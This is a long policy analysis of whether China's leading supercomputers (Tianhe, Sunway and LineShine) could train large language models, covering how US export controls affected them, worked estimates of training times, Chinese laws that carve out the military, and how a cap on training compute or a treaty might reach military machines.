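For most of the list's history, a listed body's subsidiary could buy freely if it was not listed itself, because it is a separate legal person. In September 2025 the bureau adopted an Affiliates Rule to change this, then suspended it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension's latest extension to a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earths. According to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), the rule would cover foreign companies in which listed parties together own 50 per cent or more, but would not automatically cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats or management rights. Ownership would be a poor test for military-run computers, because a company that NUDT staffed and directed would fall outside the rule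 if an unlisted investor owned it.

The United States has loosened its policy on commercial AI chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Under an accompanying statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures and screen its customers, and an independent party in the United States must test the product. NUDT's Entity List entry carries a separate licence requirement, so the new policy did not by itself make the H200 available to NUDT.

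By November, few of the chips were reaching China. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting shipment, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive told analysts on 17 November, without explaining why, that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

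### From Intel chips to LineShine

After Washington refused Intel an export licence, NUDT replaced the Intel coprocessors in Tianhe-2 with its own Matrix-2000 accelerators but kept the Intel processors. TaihuLight used a Chinese-designed processor throughout. Sugon's subsidiary Higon formed joint companies with the American chipmaker AMD. One of the Chengdu firms in this group designed chips on x86, the architecture that Intel and AMD use, until the 2019 listing put the group under a presumption that export licences would be denied.

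LineShine is the furthest step so far. The Shenzhen centre describes the machine's processors, networking, storage and system software as homegrown, according to *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. But Maruccia notes that the LX2 processor uses an instruction set from the British company Arm. He also reports that Huawei is believed to have designed the LX2. The builder has not named the designer, and ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) traces the Huawei attribution to a market research firm.

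"Homegrown" can mean that Chinese engineers designed a chip, that a Chinese factory made it, or that no foreign technology went into it at any stage. Phytium's processors were homegrown only in the first sense. For LineShine, the public evidence supports Chinese design but doesn't settle whether a Chinese factory made the chip.

Chinese institutes were working on their own chips while they could still buy American ones, so not all of this sequence was a reaction to US export restrictions. NUDT's own processors already ran support tasks in Tianhe-1A in 2010. TaihuLight topped the TOP500 sixteen months after the first listing, which is too short a time to design a new processor and build the world's fastest computer around it.

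### Delay or acceleration

US officials defend the export restrictions by arguing that American chips should not help China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. They can point to setbacks for China, starting with the collapse of the original plan to expand Tianhe-2. LineShine has no accelerators, which ITPro suggests may be a result of the chip bans, and it is weaker at AI arithmetic than its rank implies. It is also less energy-efficient than El Capitan, the leading American machine. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) lists LineShine at 2.198 exaflops for 42.2 megawatts and El Capitan at 1.809 exaflops for 29.7 megawatts, which means El Capitan does about 17 per cent more work per watt.

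Critics reply that denial gave Chinese chip designers customers who could no longer buy abroad, and taught Beijing not to rely on foreign suppliers. Their best evidence is the H200 episode, because Beijing held back chips that Washington was willing to sell. James (2026) wrote in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that Nvidia had returned too late because domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market. But this evidence is about commercial AI chips, and a government that wanted self-reliance anyway might have done the same without any listings.

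The supercomputer record fits a delay followed by greater independence better than it fits either claim alone. The length of the delay can only be guessed, because China stopped submitting its best machines to the TOP500 for several years. The nine-year gap between TaihuLight's last first place and LineShine's debut may therefore reflect secrecy more than engineering. The critics have the stronger case about the present, since China now has a machine at the top of the ranking that probably needs no American supplier.

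### Denying supply and overseeing use

A compute cap depends on knowing what a machine runs, and denying exports doesn't provide that information. The licensing office learns mainly from export applications, which describe intended purchases and can't show what a supercomputer has run. Few exporters apply when they expect a refusal. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its new end-use controls on supercomputers and chip factories would bring about five extra applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced chips.

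Selling the chips did not show the US government what the machines ran either. In 2015, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 contained many American processors, but the Bureau of Industry and Security could say only what it believed they ran. Sales do let a government impose conditions through the supplier. A buyer who wants more chips, spare parts or software updates has to keep dealing with the seller, who can require an answer or a check before each delivery. The US government used this leverage to require customer screening in the H200 licences, and location checks on chips depend on it too.

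Under a rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of those operations. A foreign data centre that later starts serving such customers needs authorisation even for chips it already has. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that officials will review applications case by case. The rule works only because data centres want American chips, and it checks who the customer is without revealing what the customer trains. It still comes closer to overseeing use than anything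 in the Entity List.

Such conditions are easy to overrate. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026) reports on a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, which the Commerce Department cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found an empty building at the company's address, and corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions. If officials could not establish who was behind a commercial buyer, they would have struggled to police a military university that had already bought goods under another name. NUDT would also have had good reason to refuse terms that exposed weapons simulations.

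Denying exports gave up the chance to offer better processors in return for disclosure. That chance was probably worth more at the civilian centres in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, which serve scientists who publish their work and whose managers might have accepted some disclosure. However, denial does not need the operator's consent, so unlike a reporting duty, it can limit the hardware an army gets even when the army refuses every inspection. Once the army has a machine, denial does not limit how long it runs or what it trains.

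Foreign governments have little leverage over LineShine. The only foreign technology it is publicly known to use is Arm's instruction set, which specifies the commands a processor accepts. Designers can use it to build compatible chips without giving Arm access to the finished computer.

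## How well these machines can train large language models

The processors in the newest Tianhe, Sunway and LineShine supercomputers can all do 16-bit arithmetic, and researchers have trained neural networks on each of them. A training run using the whole of the Sunway successor or LineShine could perform 10^25 FLOP in roughly two to four months, and 10^26 FLOP in between one and a half and a little over three years. Both estimates are extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

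### The three processors

NUDT designed the MT-3000 chip for the newest Tianhe machines. It has 16 general-purpose cores and four groups of processors called "acceleration clusters", each with 24 digital signal processors and its own memory. A training program can use about 20 gigabytes of memory in each cluster and fetch about 30 gigabytes a second from it. In *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers*, Lu, Luan and colleagues (2026) put the whole chip's memory bandwidth at about 120 gigabytes a second.

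*LifeTrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives each cluster of the MT-3000 chip a 16-bit peak of 8.1 trillion FLOP/s. That figure must count a multiply-add as one operation, because the paper's benchmarks treat 5.26 trillion multiply-adds a second as 65 per cent of peak. The usual convention, which Nvidia follows for the H100, counts a multiply-add as two operations. On that count, a cluster peaks at about 16.2 trillion FLOP/s and the whole chip at about 65 trillion. Using the uncorrected peak would make the chip's utilisation look twice as high as it is.

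The Sunway successor uses the SW26010-Pro, a 390-core chip with a 16-bit peak of 55.3 trillion FLOP/s. LineShine's LX2 is much faster, at 241 trillion. Dongarra describes it as a 304-core processor with matrix units built into the cores, whereas most AI systems use separate accelerators. It has a small, fast memory beside the cores and a larger, slower one outside the package.

| | MT-3000 | SW26010-Pro | LX2 | Nvidia H100 |
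|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 65 | 55 | 241 | 989 |
| Chips per H100-equivalent | 15 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 usable | 96 | 32 fast, 256 slower | 80 |
| Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 120 | 307 | 4,000 from the fast part | 3,350 |
| Operations per byte needed to stay busy | 540 | 180 | 60 | 300 |

The bottom row shows peak speed divided by bandwidth. By that measure, only the MT-3000 is clearly worse than an H100. The other two chips have different weaknesses, which show up in the experiments.

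### Why slow memory holds training back

An MT-3000 cluster takes two-thirds of a second to read its 20 gigabytes of memory once, while an H100 reads all 80 gigabytes of its memory in about a fortieth of a second.

Matrix multiplication can make up for this by reusing data, but only if large enough blocks of numbers fit in the small memories next to the arithmetic units. For 32-bit numbers, Lu and colleagues calculate that a cluster must do 135 multiply-adds for every byte it fetches to stay fully busy. The largest blocks that fit in a single signal processor's memory allow fewer than 15, which would limit the cluster to about 11 per cent of its peak. The programmers get round this by fetching a block from main memory once and broadcasting it to all 24 signal processors, each of which combines it with a different part of the other matrix. With this method and hand-written assembly code, the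 cluster reaches 65 to 70 per cent of its peak on large multiplications.

Broadcasting does not help when there is little data to reuse. At the end of each training step, for example, the program has to read and write every parameter, its correction and its running averages, to do only a few operations on each. This kind of work takes up a larger share of the time as the multiplications get faster.

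Data moves between clusters even more slowly, at about 3.7 gigabytes a second in *LifeTrain*'s measurements. H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second. Companies that train on Nvidia hardware often split each layer of a model across several chips, which then combine their partial results within every layer. Nvidia's links are fast enough for this, but it wastes a lot of time on an MT-3000.

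### RATrain on the Tianhe processor

*LifeTrain* comes from Beihang University, a civilian university in Beijing that also does a good deal of defence research. Its training software, RATrain, splits a model into consecutive groups of layers and places each group on its own cluster or clusters. Only the results at the boundaries between groups need to cross the slow links during the forward and backward passes. To save memory, RATrain discards most of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them before the backward pass needs them, preferably while the cluster would otherwise be idle.

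Lu and colleagues compared this with methods from GPU training, which they rewrote for the MT-3000. Splitting individual layers across clusters made training about 20 per cent slower for models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. Recomputing the intermediate results at the usual moment, when the backward pass cannot continue without them, made it 36 per cent slower. When they tried to keep all the intermediate results, the program ran out of memory. They report two different times, 1,593 and 1,790 seconds per step, for what appears to be the same 32-billion-parameter setup, but an error of 10 per cent or so would not change any conclusion about large training runs.

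In the largest experiment, the team trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with about 6.74 billion parameters, on 1,024 clusters, which means 256 chips. It processed 112,791 tokens a second. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the training speed:

**6 × 6.74 × 10^9 × 112,791 ≈ 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s**

The 256 chips have a combined peak of about 1.66 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 27 per cent. The peak stated in the paper would give 55 per cent, which is higher than on most H100 clusters. The 256 chips have the same combined peak speed as about 17 H100s, or roughly two standard Nvidia servers.

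A smaller run allows a rough comparison with GPUs. On 64 MT-3000s, the same model trained at 29,070 tokens a second. On eight Nvidia A800s, a version of the older A100 for the Chinese market, it trained at 20,914 to 25,702 tokens a second across three common software packages. It took about seven MT-3000s to match one A800 running the fastest package, although five would match its peak performance. According to the paper, the A800 runs were for reference, not a strict comparison of hardware.

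The team also tested whether RATrain's rescheduling changes what the model learns. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 1.028 billion tokens twice, once with RATrain and once with a conventional schedule, using the same data and initial weights. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, never differed by more than 0.081 per cent between the two runs. This is good evidence that the software trains the model correctly. But each run lasted only about 245 steps, or ten hours at the reported speed, and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 240,000th of 10^25. The team probably started from Meta's published weights, because the final loss of 1.83 is far too low for a model trained from random weights for 245 steps. If so, the test was closer to fine-tuning than to training a new model.

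### Scaling up to a whole Tianhe machine

At RATrain's speed, 256 chips would take about 70 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require about 65,000 chips, assuming that speed increased in exact proportion to the number of chips.

In the published test, going from 256 to 1,024 clusters raised training speed 3.88 times, or 97 per cent of the ideal, but the team also increased the amount of text per step in the same proportion, to 16.8 million tokens. Each step took 149 seconds, which left plenty of time to exchange corrections over slow links. Scaling up the same way to 65,000 chips would put about 4.3 billion tokens in every step, so a run on 8.3 trillion tokens would update the model fewer than 2,000 times. Models learn poorly from so few updates, so the operator would have to use smaller steps and lose more time to communication.

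Training larger models efficiently is also difficult. Lu and colleagues got a 70-billion-parameter model to run on 96 clusters, but at only 233 tokens a second, about 6 per cent utilisation. Each copy of the model filled a pipeline of 48 stages and received just 16 small batches per step. The last stage waited 47 turns for its first batch, and each stage worked for only 16 turns out of 63. More batches per step would remove most of this idle time, but would also make the steps larger again. The experiment was meant to find the smallest setup that could hold the model, so 6 per cent is not the best the chip can do. Nobody has yet published a fast run of a model that size on MT-3000s.

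The number of MT-3000s in any Tianhe machine is also unclear. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* notes that Tianhe-3 has appeared in papers competing for the Gordon Bell prize but never on the TOP500 list, so it has no official processor count. A Tianhe machine with a 64-bit peak of 10^18 FLOP/s would hold about 62,000 of the chips. Their arithmetic units appear to handle four 16-bit numbers in place of one 64-bit number, so the machine's 16-bit peak would be about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, equal to that of about 4,000 H100s. At RATrain's 27 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 105 days, though 27 per cent is optimistic at that scale for the reasons above.

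### BaGuaLu on Sunway

The Sunway successor has a much stronger record, because researchers have trained models on nearly the whole machine. In 2022 a team that included researchers from Tsinghua University published BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on about 96,000 SW26010-Pro chips. With a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, it reached 1.002 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 19 per cent of the chips' combined 16-bit peak of about 5.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

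BaGuaLu's models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so they need far less computation per token than 14.5 trillion parameters would suggest. Around the same time, another Chinese team trained a 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts on 512 GPUs in ten days. Even if those GPUs had been H100s running at peak speed, the run would have used less than a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP.

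The BaGuaLu team also reported that the system could train a model of 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. This means that the machine had enough memory to hold such a model and run training steps on it. The team did not train the model long enough to make it useful, and at 10^18 FLOP/s they could not have done so in any reasonable time.

BaGuaLu's speed is therefore the most useful part of the result. A dense model might run faster than BaGuaLu's because it avoids the constant traffic between experts on different chips, or slower if the programmers had tuned the system closely to BaGuaLu's design. Work on a different problem suggests that about 20 per cent of peak speed is typical of the machine. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, simulated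 combustion in rocket engines on 98,304 Sunway chips, using neural networks to replace the slowest chemistry calculations. They reached 1.186 × 10^18 FLOP/s with mostly 16-bit arithmetic, or 21.8 per cent of peak. The networks were already trained, so the simulation used them only for inference.

Their results also show why lower precision helps less than the chip's specifications suggest. The chip's 16-bit peak is four times its 32-bit peak, but switching precision made the simulation only 2.7 times faster, partly because the Sunway chip has no dedicated circuits for functions such as exponentials, which neural networks use between matrix multiplications. Guo and colleagues name this as a major cause of inefficiency in running the networks. It would also make language models less efficient, because their attention layers calculate an exponential for every pair of tokens they compare.

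### LineShine

LineShine's peak 16-bit speed is about twice that of the Sunway successor, at roughly 11 × 10^18 FLOP/s over some 22,700 nodes with two LX2 processors each. Each processor's fast memory easily keeps the matrix units supplied with data but holds only 32 gigabytes. (One passage in Dongarra's report gives 64, but elsewhere the report gives that figure for a two-processor node.) At 16 bytes per parameter, 2 billion parameters would fill that memory. A 200-billion-parameter model would therefore have to be spread over at least 100 processors, which is no obstacle on a machine with more than 45,000. Each node has network links of 1.6 trillion bits a second, which is several times the bandwidth between typical H100 servers, relative to computing speed.

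The software is probably a bigger limit than the hardware. LineShine's libraries work with PyTorch, the standard toolkit for AI research, so developers need not start from scratch. But Dongarra reports that new routines for attention ran on average 13.6 times faster than the best existing ones. The older routines therefore reached less than a tenth of the available speed, and other parts of the software may be just as immature.

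It is uncertain how much of the machine's peak of 11 × 10^18 FLOP/s a real training run could use. The machine reached 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 72 per cent of peak, on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that solves a huge system of equations mainly with 16-bit matrix multiplications. This is close to a best case because the benchmark is almost all multiplication. For 64-bit work, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives about 80 per cent. For AI training, TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* reports 1.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 40,960 processors. If that run used 16-bit arithmetic, utilisation was about 16 per cent.

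Assuming 20 per cent utilisation is therefore slightly optimistic but in line with Sunway, and gives 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Better software could raise utilisation. Nvidia's users get 40 per cent partly because thousands of engineers have spent years improving the same routines.

### How long a large training run would take

The table applies these speeds to the two thresholds from the laws and assumes that the machine does nothing else.

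| System | H100-equivalents | Training speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 MT-3000s, as in RATrain | 17 | 4.6 × 10^15 | 70 years | 700 years |
| Tianhe machine with a 64-bit peak of 10^18 (estimate) | 4,000 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 105 days | 2.9 years |
| Sunway successor, as in BaGuaLu | 5,400 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| LineShine at an assumed 20 per cent | 11,000 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 53 days | 530 days |
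| 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent | 100,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3 days | 29 days |

If LineShine ran at the speed TechRadar gives, rather than at the assumed 20 per cent, it would need 75 days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about two years for one of 10^26 FLOP.

Real runs would take longer. Suppose each of Sunway's 96,000 chips fails on average once in ten years, which would be good for a computer part. A chip somewhere in the machine would then fail about every 55 minutes. Operators, like AI companies, regularly save the state of the model and restart from the last copy after a failure, but each restart takes time. The experiments above were too short to show how reliably these machines run over several months.

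If a national centre gave one user the whole of LineShine for 53 days, it would have to turn away its climate scientists and chemists for that time. On a tenth of the machine, the same run would take about a year and a half. A run of 10^26 FLOP on a tenth of the machine would take more than 14 years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

A useful model can need much less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Sunway successor would take 38 days to do this at BaGuaLu's speed, and LineShine would take 17 days at 20 per cent utilisation. Neither figure includes the failed attempts and smaller trial runs that come before a successful one. DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic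 for much of the work, which these supercomputers might not support.

At least two of these machines have the hardware to train a model that would have been competitive less than two years ago. FLOP counts don't show whether their operators have the data, staff and experience to do it.

### Commercial clusters are much larger

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, whose combined 16-bit peak is nine times that of LineShine. Given the difference in utilisation, the data centre can train models roughly eighteen times as fast. AI companies have since built larger sites with faster chips.

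For a Chinese government that wants to train a model, the comparison with other Chinese systems matters more. The computer maker Sugon has an AI system of 100,000 accelerator cards. Even if each card had only a third of an H100's speed, the system would equal about 33,000 H100s, three times the speed of LineShine and six times that of the Sunway successor. It would also run software written for AI from the start.

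China's fastest supercomputer by the TOP500 measure is a middling AI cluster. The Sunway successor and a large Tianhe machine are even smaller. None is a sensible first choice for a developer who can rent commercial accelerators, and none could keep up with frontier companies, which can finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in weeks. They are still large enough to be useful to an organisation that cannot or will not use a commercial provider and can wait a few months for a result.

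### Fine-tuning and inference need far less

These training times are all for pre-training, in which a model starts from random parameters and learns from trillions of tokens. An army can skip that stage by downloading a published model and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on the army's own documents. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of 10^25 FLOP. The 256 chips in the RATrain experiment would need about a day, if they ran the larger model as efficiently as the small one. The team's correctness test came close to demonstrating such fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model.

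Reinforcement learning is an exception. The model writes many answers to each problem, and the training program rewards the good ones. Developers of reasoning models now do so much of this that it can take about as much computation as pre-training. Most of that computation is inference, used to generate the answers, so a machine that is slow at inference is poorly suited to this kind of training.

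Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. That is little arithmetic, but when serving one user, the chip has to read every parameter from memory for each token. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fills about 13.5 gigabytes, so an MT-3000 reading 120 gigabytes a second can produce about nine tokens a second for a single user. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the parameters to produce tokens for all of them.

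Lu and colleagues built a system called THInfer to run large language models on the Tianhe processor. With a 7-billion-parameter model and short prompts, eight Tianhe chips produced 781 tokens a second, against 481 for two Nvidia V100S cards running standard software. The researchers chose eight chips to match the peak speed of the Nvidia cards, but they appear to have counted a multiply-add as one operation for the Tianhe chip and two for Nvidia's. If so, the Tianhe chips had twice the peak speed but produced 1.6 times as many tokens. With a 13-billion-parameter model and the same short prompts, they produced fewer tokens a second than the V100S cards.

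The V100S pair could not run a 70-billion-parameter model because the parameters alone take up more than twice the cards' combined memory. Eight MT-3000s, which have ten times as much memory as the pair, generated 64 tokens a second. That is slow for eight chips, but a large Tianhe machine has thousands of such groups. If 62,000 chips worked in independent groups of eight, they would produce about half a million tokens a second, enough to summarise a very large archive of intercepted messages or reports in a few days. A military user may find this a more practical use of a Tianhe machine than training a rival to the best commercial models.

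### Has a military body trained a frontier model?

None of these experiments shows a Chinese military body training a frontier-scale language model. Beihang's researchers trained small models or ran existing ones, and they did not name the site where they ran RATrain. BaGuaLu reports the training speed of a very large model whose training was not finished. The LineShine applications in Dongarra's report include AI models for weather and for the forces between atoms, some with billions of parameters, but no language model. It is unknown whether the PLA has secretly trained a large model on one of these machines.

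NUDT designed the MT-3000, and its engineers presumably know the chip better than the Beihang team, who had to write their fastest routines by hand in assembly language. NUDT's engineers might therefore get well above 27 per cent utilisation. But better programming would not raise the chip's peak speed or memory bandwidth, so the best result on a given number of chips is perhaps two or three times RATrain's.

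A military body that wanted a large model would probably do better to install ordinary AI accelerators. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a family of Chinese language models that scaled to a trillion parameters on clusters of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The developers still had to do a lot of engineering to check the accuracy of the calculations, balance the work between chips and reduce the time that chips spent waiting for each other. But they have released the models and the supporting infrastructure openly, so an army could start from their work. An army could not do the same with the MT-3000, because the published systems for it are research prototypes that have run on a few hundred chips at most.

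About 5,000 H100-equivalents of such accelerators at 40 per cent utilisation would match LineShine's assumed training speed. That is a twentieth of the computing power of xAI's data centre when it opened in 2024. The army would have to compete with Chinese companies for the chips, and US controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Chinese factories can produce. The best argument for using an existing supercomputer is that it has already been bought. Still, 5,000 H100-equivalents is a modest order for a large state, and a cluster of that size on a military base could train models without appearing in a ranking of supercomputers.

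## Whether a compute cap could bind military machines

Any cap on military machines is hypothetical for now, because China appears to have no law that limits the computation in a training run or makes developers announce a large run in advance. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Outsiders could more easily miss a lower-ranking rule, such as a ministry's instruction to state-owned data centres.

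### What Chinese rules cover now

Some existing rules apply to large computers but do not limit what is trained on them. An energy review of a new data centre covers its electricity use, and registration in a computing network covers capacity that outside users can rent. Officials can learn from either that a large machine exists.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI in Article 20. According to the law firm Linklaters, the article promotes algorithm research, training data and computing power, and calls for stronger risk monitoring. Legal 500 says it creates no detailed duties for companies.

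The rules that matter most to developers apply when they offer a model to the public. Companies such as DeepSeek must pass a security assessment and complete a dual filing process, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026*. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A military university or a civilian supercomputing centre that trained a model for its own staff would therefore fall outside the measures, and the university would not need a military exemption.

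### The clauses on military networks and data

Two broader laws treat the military separately. Under Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law, the Central Military Commission "shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Article 54 of the 2021 Data Security Law gives the Commission the same job for military data, which it must carry out "in accordance with this Law", according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, a United Nations database.

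Both laws cover computer networks and data in general rather than training compute, but they show how Chinese legislators handled the military when writing such rules. A compute law would probably contain a similar clause. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

The exception in the Cybersecurity Law covers military networks, while the one in the Data Security Law covers military data. If a weapons laboratory sent files to the civilian centre in Guangzhou, the computer would stay under civilian regulators, but the files would probably count as military data. Under Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law, both that law and the secrecy laws apply to a network that handles state secrets, so secret work alone does not exempt a civilian centre from civilian regulation.

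Article 76 defines a network broadly enough to include a supercomputer, but it does not define a military network. A closed military partition could plausibly qualify as one, though the law does not specify who would decide.

### The argument from divided authority

These clauses support an argument that a civilian cap could not reach China's military supercomputers. It has three premises:

- civilian regulators have no authority over military bodies;
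- the supercomputers answer to military bodies;
- the military has no equivalent rule of its own.

The argument is strongest on the powers of civilian agencies. Article 6 of the Data Security Law, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), divides supervision among sector ministries, the police, state security bodies and the cyberspace regulator, none of which commands the PLA. Their penalties are also better suited to companies than to armies. For the gravest breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, they can fine an operator up to 10 million yuan, and for some they can suspend its business or revoke its licence, but NUDT has no comparable business to suspend. Even civilian state agencies are treated differently from companies. Under Article 72, a higher-level or otherwise responsible agency orders them to correct the fault, and for a military university the higher level is the Central Military Commission.

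The National People's Congress has wider powers than the agencies. China's constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible to it, so it could pass a cap that explicitly covered the armed forces. In practice, the decision would belong to Xi Jinping, who chairs that commission and leads the Party. He also chairs the Party's National Security Commission, presumably the "central leading institution" that coordinates data security under Article 5 of the Data Security Law. Civilian and military authority are therefore separate at the level of ministries, but both are under Xi. The military clauses in existing law reflect what China's leaders have preferred so far, and those leaders could choose differently for AI training.

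Most of the famous supercomputers are in civilian-run centres, not under military control. Article 76 counts a network's owners, managers and service providers as operators, so a cap with the same definition would bind these centres even where NUDT designed the processors. Tianjin's case is less certain because its council includes NUDT members. Military bodies do control any computer on NUDT's own campus and the hypersonics machine at the PLA-led aerodynamics centre.

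The cap's effect would also depend heavily on whether it applied to developers or to the operators of computing centres. An army unit training a model in Guangzhou could claim that a limit on developers did not apply to it. A ban on hosting runs above the limit would require the centre to refuse the job regardless of who submitted it. The ban on hosting is better law, but a centre director would need strong political backing to turn away the PLA.

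Outsiders cannot tell whether the military has its own limit, because the Commission does not publish all of its rules. The two laws already direct it to regulate military networks and data, and it could also order NUDT to limit its computing. It might do so to save machine time for weapons simulations, or to stop units from training models that nobody has tested. NUDT's leaders would probably obey such an order more readily than a company obeys a regulator. But the Commission could secretly cancel the order at any time, so foreign governments could not rely on it.

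A civilian cap would therefore cover most of the machines whose training speed can be estimated, but not the machines of unknown size on military sites. It could also push work from civilian machines to military ones. An army unit that now rents time at a national centre would have a reason to buy its own cluster, or to have part of the centre declared a military network.

### Limiting the run or limiting the hardware

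If a cap limited each training run to 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, LineShine could reach it in a little over five days at 20 per cent utilisation. The rest of the year would be free for climate models and chemistry. Scientists would hardly notice the cap, but a user could also exceed it without attracting much attention. To enforce it, the operator would have to recognise one job among thousands as training and add up its operations.

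The rule also needs to count training compute cumulatively, as the EU's does. Otherwise a user could stop just below the limit, save the model and resume training from another account.

A closed military partition makes enforcement harder still. The civilian operator would know how many nodes the army had reserved and for how long, so it could calculate an upper limit on the computation. But it could not tell whether any of that computation was training, or check a claim that the army had used the time to simulate missiles. A quarter of LineShine could perform nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model larger than DeepSeek-V3.

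A cap on the hardware at one site avoids these difficulties, because it counts every node, whether the army or climate scientists use it, but it is hard to set at a useful level. To keep a site below 10^25 FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation, the cap would have to be about 800 H100-equivalents. LineShine, with about 11,000, and the Sunway successor, with about 5,400, would both exceed it. A cap of 12,000 would allow both, but a site with that many efficient AI chips could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

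Operators could also dispute where a site ends. An army that wanted more hardware could build a second cluster across the road and connect the buildings by fibre. A workable rule would have to count together all computers linked closely enough to train one model, wherever they are.

Commercial developers could also get round a limit on Chinese sites by training abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that frontier training by Chinese developers still depends largely on foreign hardware in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100, which they reach through offshore partners. A cap on training runs could still apply to these developers abroad, unlike a cap on sites in China. The PLA is less likely to send secret data to a foreign data centre, so a limit on domestic sites might restrict the army more than the companies.

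### A treaty that binds the state itself

Arms control treaties are meant to limit armed forces, which domestic laws often exempt. A cap on hardware would resemble the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and made the naval powers scrap dozens of them. A cap on training runs would resemble the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

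*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed draft agreement on AI, with both treaties as precedents. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries enforcing the agreement.

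Article IV of the draft binds governments as well as companies. It forbids training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Each country promises not to "conduct training runs above these thresholds" itself and not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to do so. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the coalition's technical staff must have supervised access to the training code and data.

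The article has no exception for armed forces. The technical body can authorise larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. However, the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could block an exemption for the other's military.

Most military fine-tuning would stay below the 10^22 threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach it only after training on about 24 billion tokens, a very large collection of documents. The PLA could fine-tune a published model on its own reports without showing those reports to American inspectors, although the draft's hardware rules would probably still cover the computer it used.

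Those rules apply to any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s, and Article II gives "every supercomputer" as an example. Article V allows such clusters only in facilities that the country has declared and that others can monitor. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even under optimistic assumptions.

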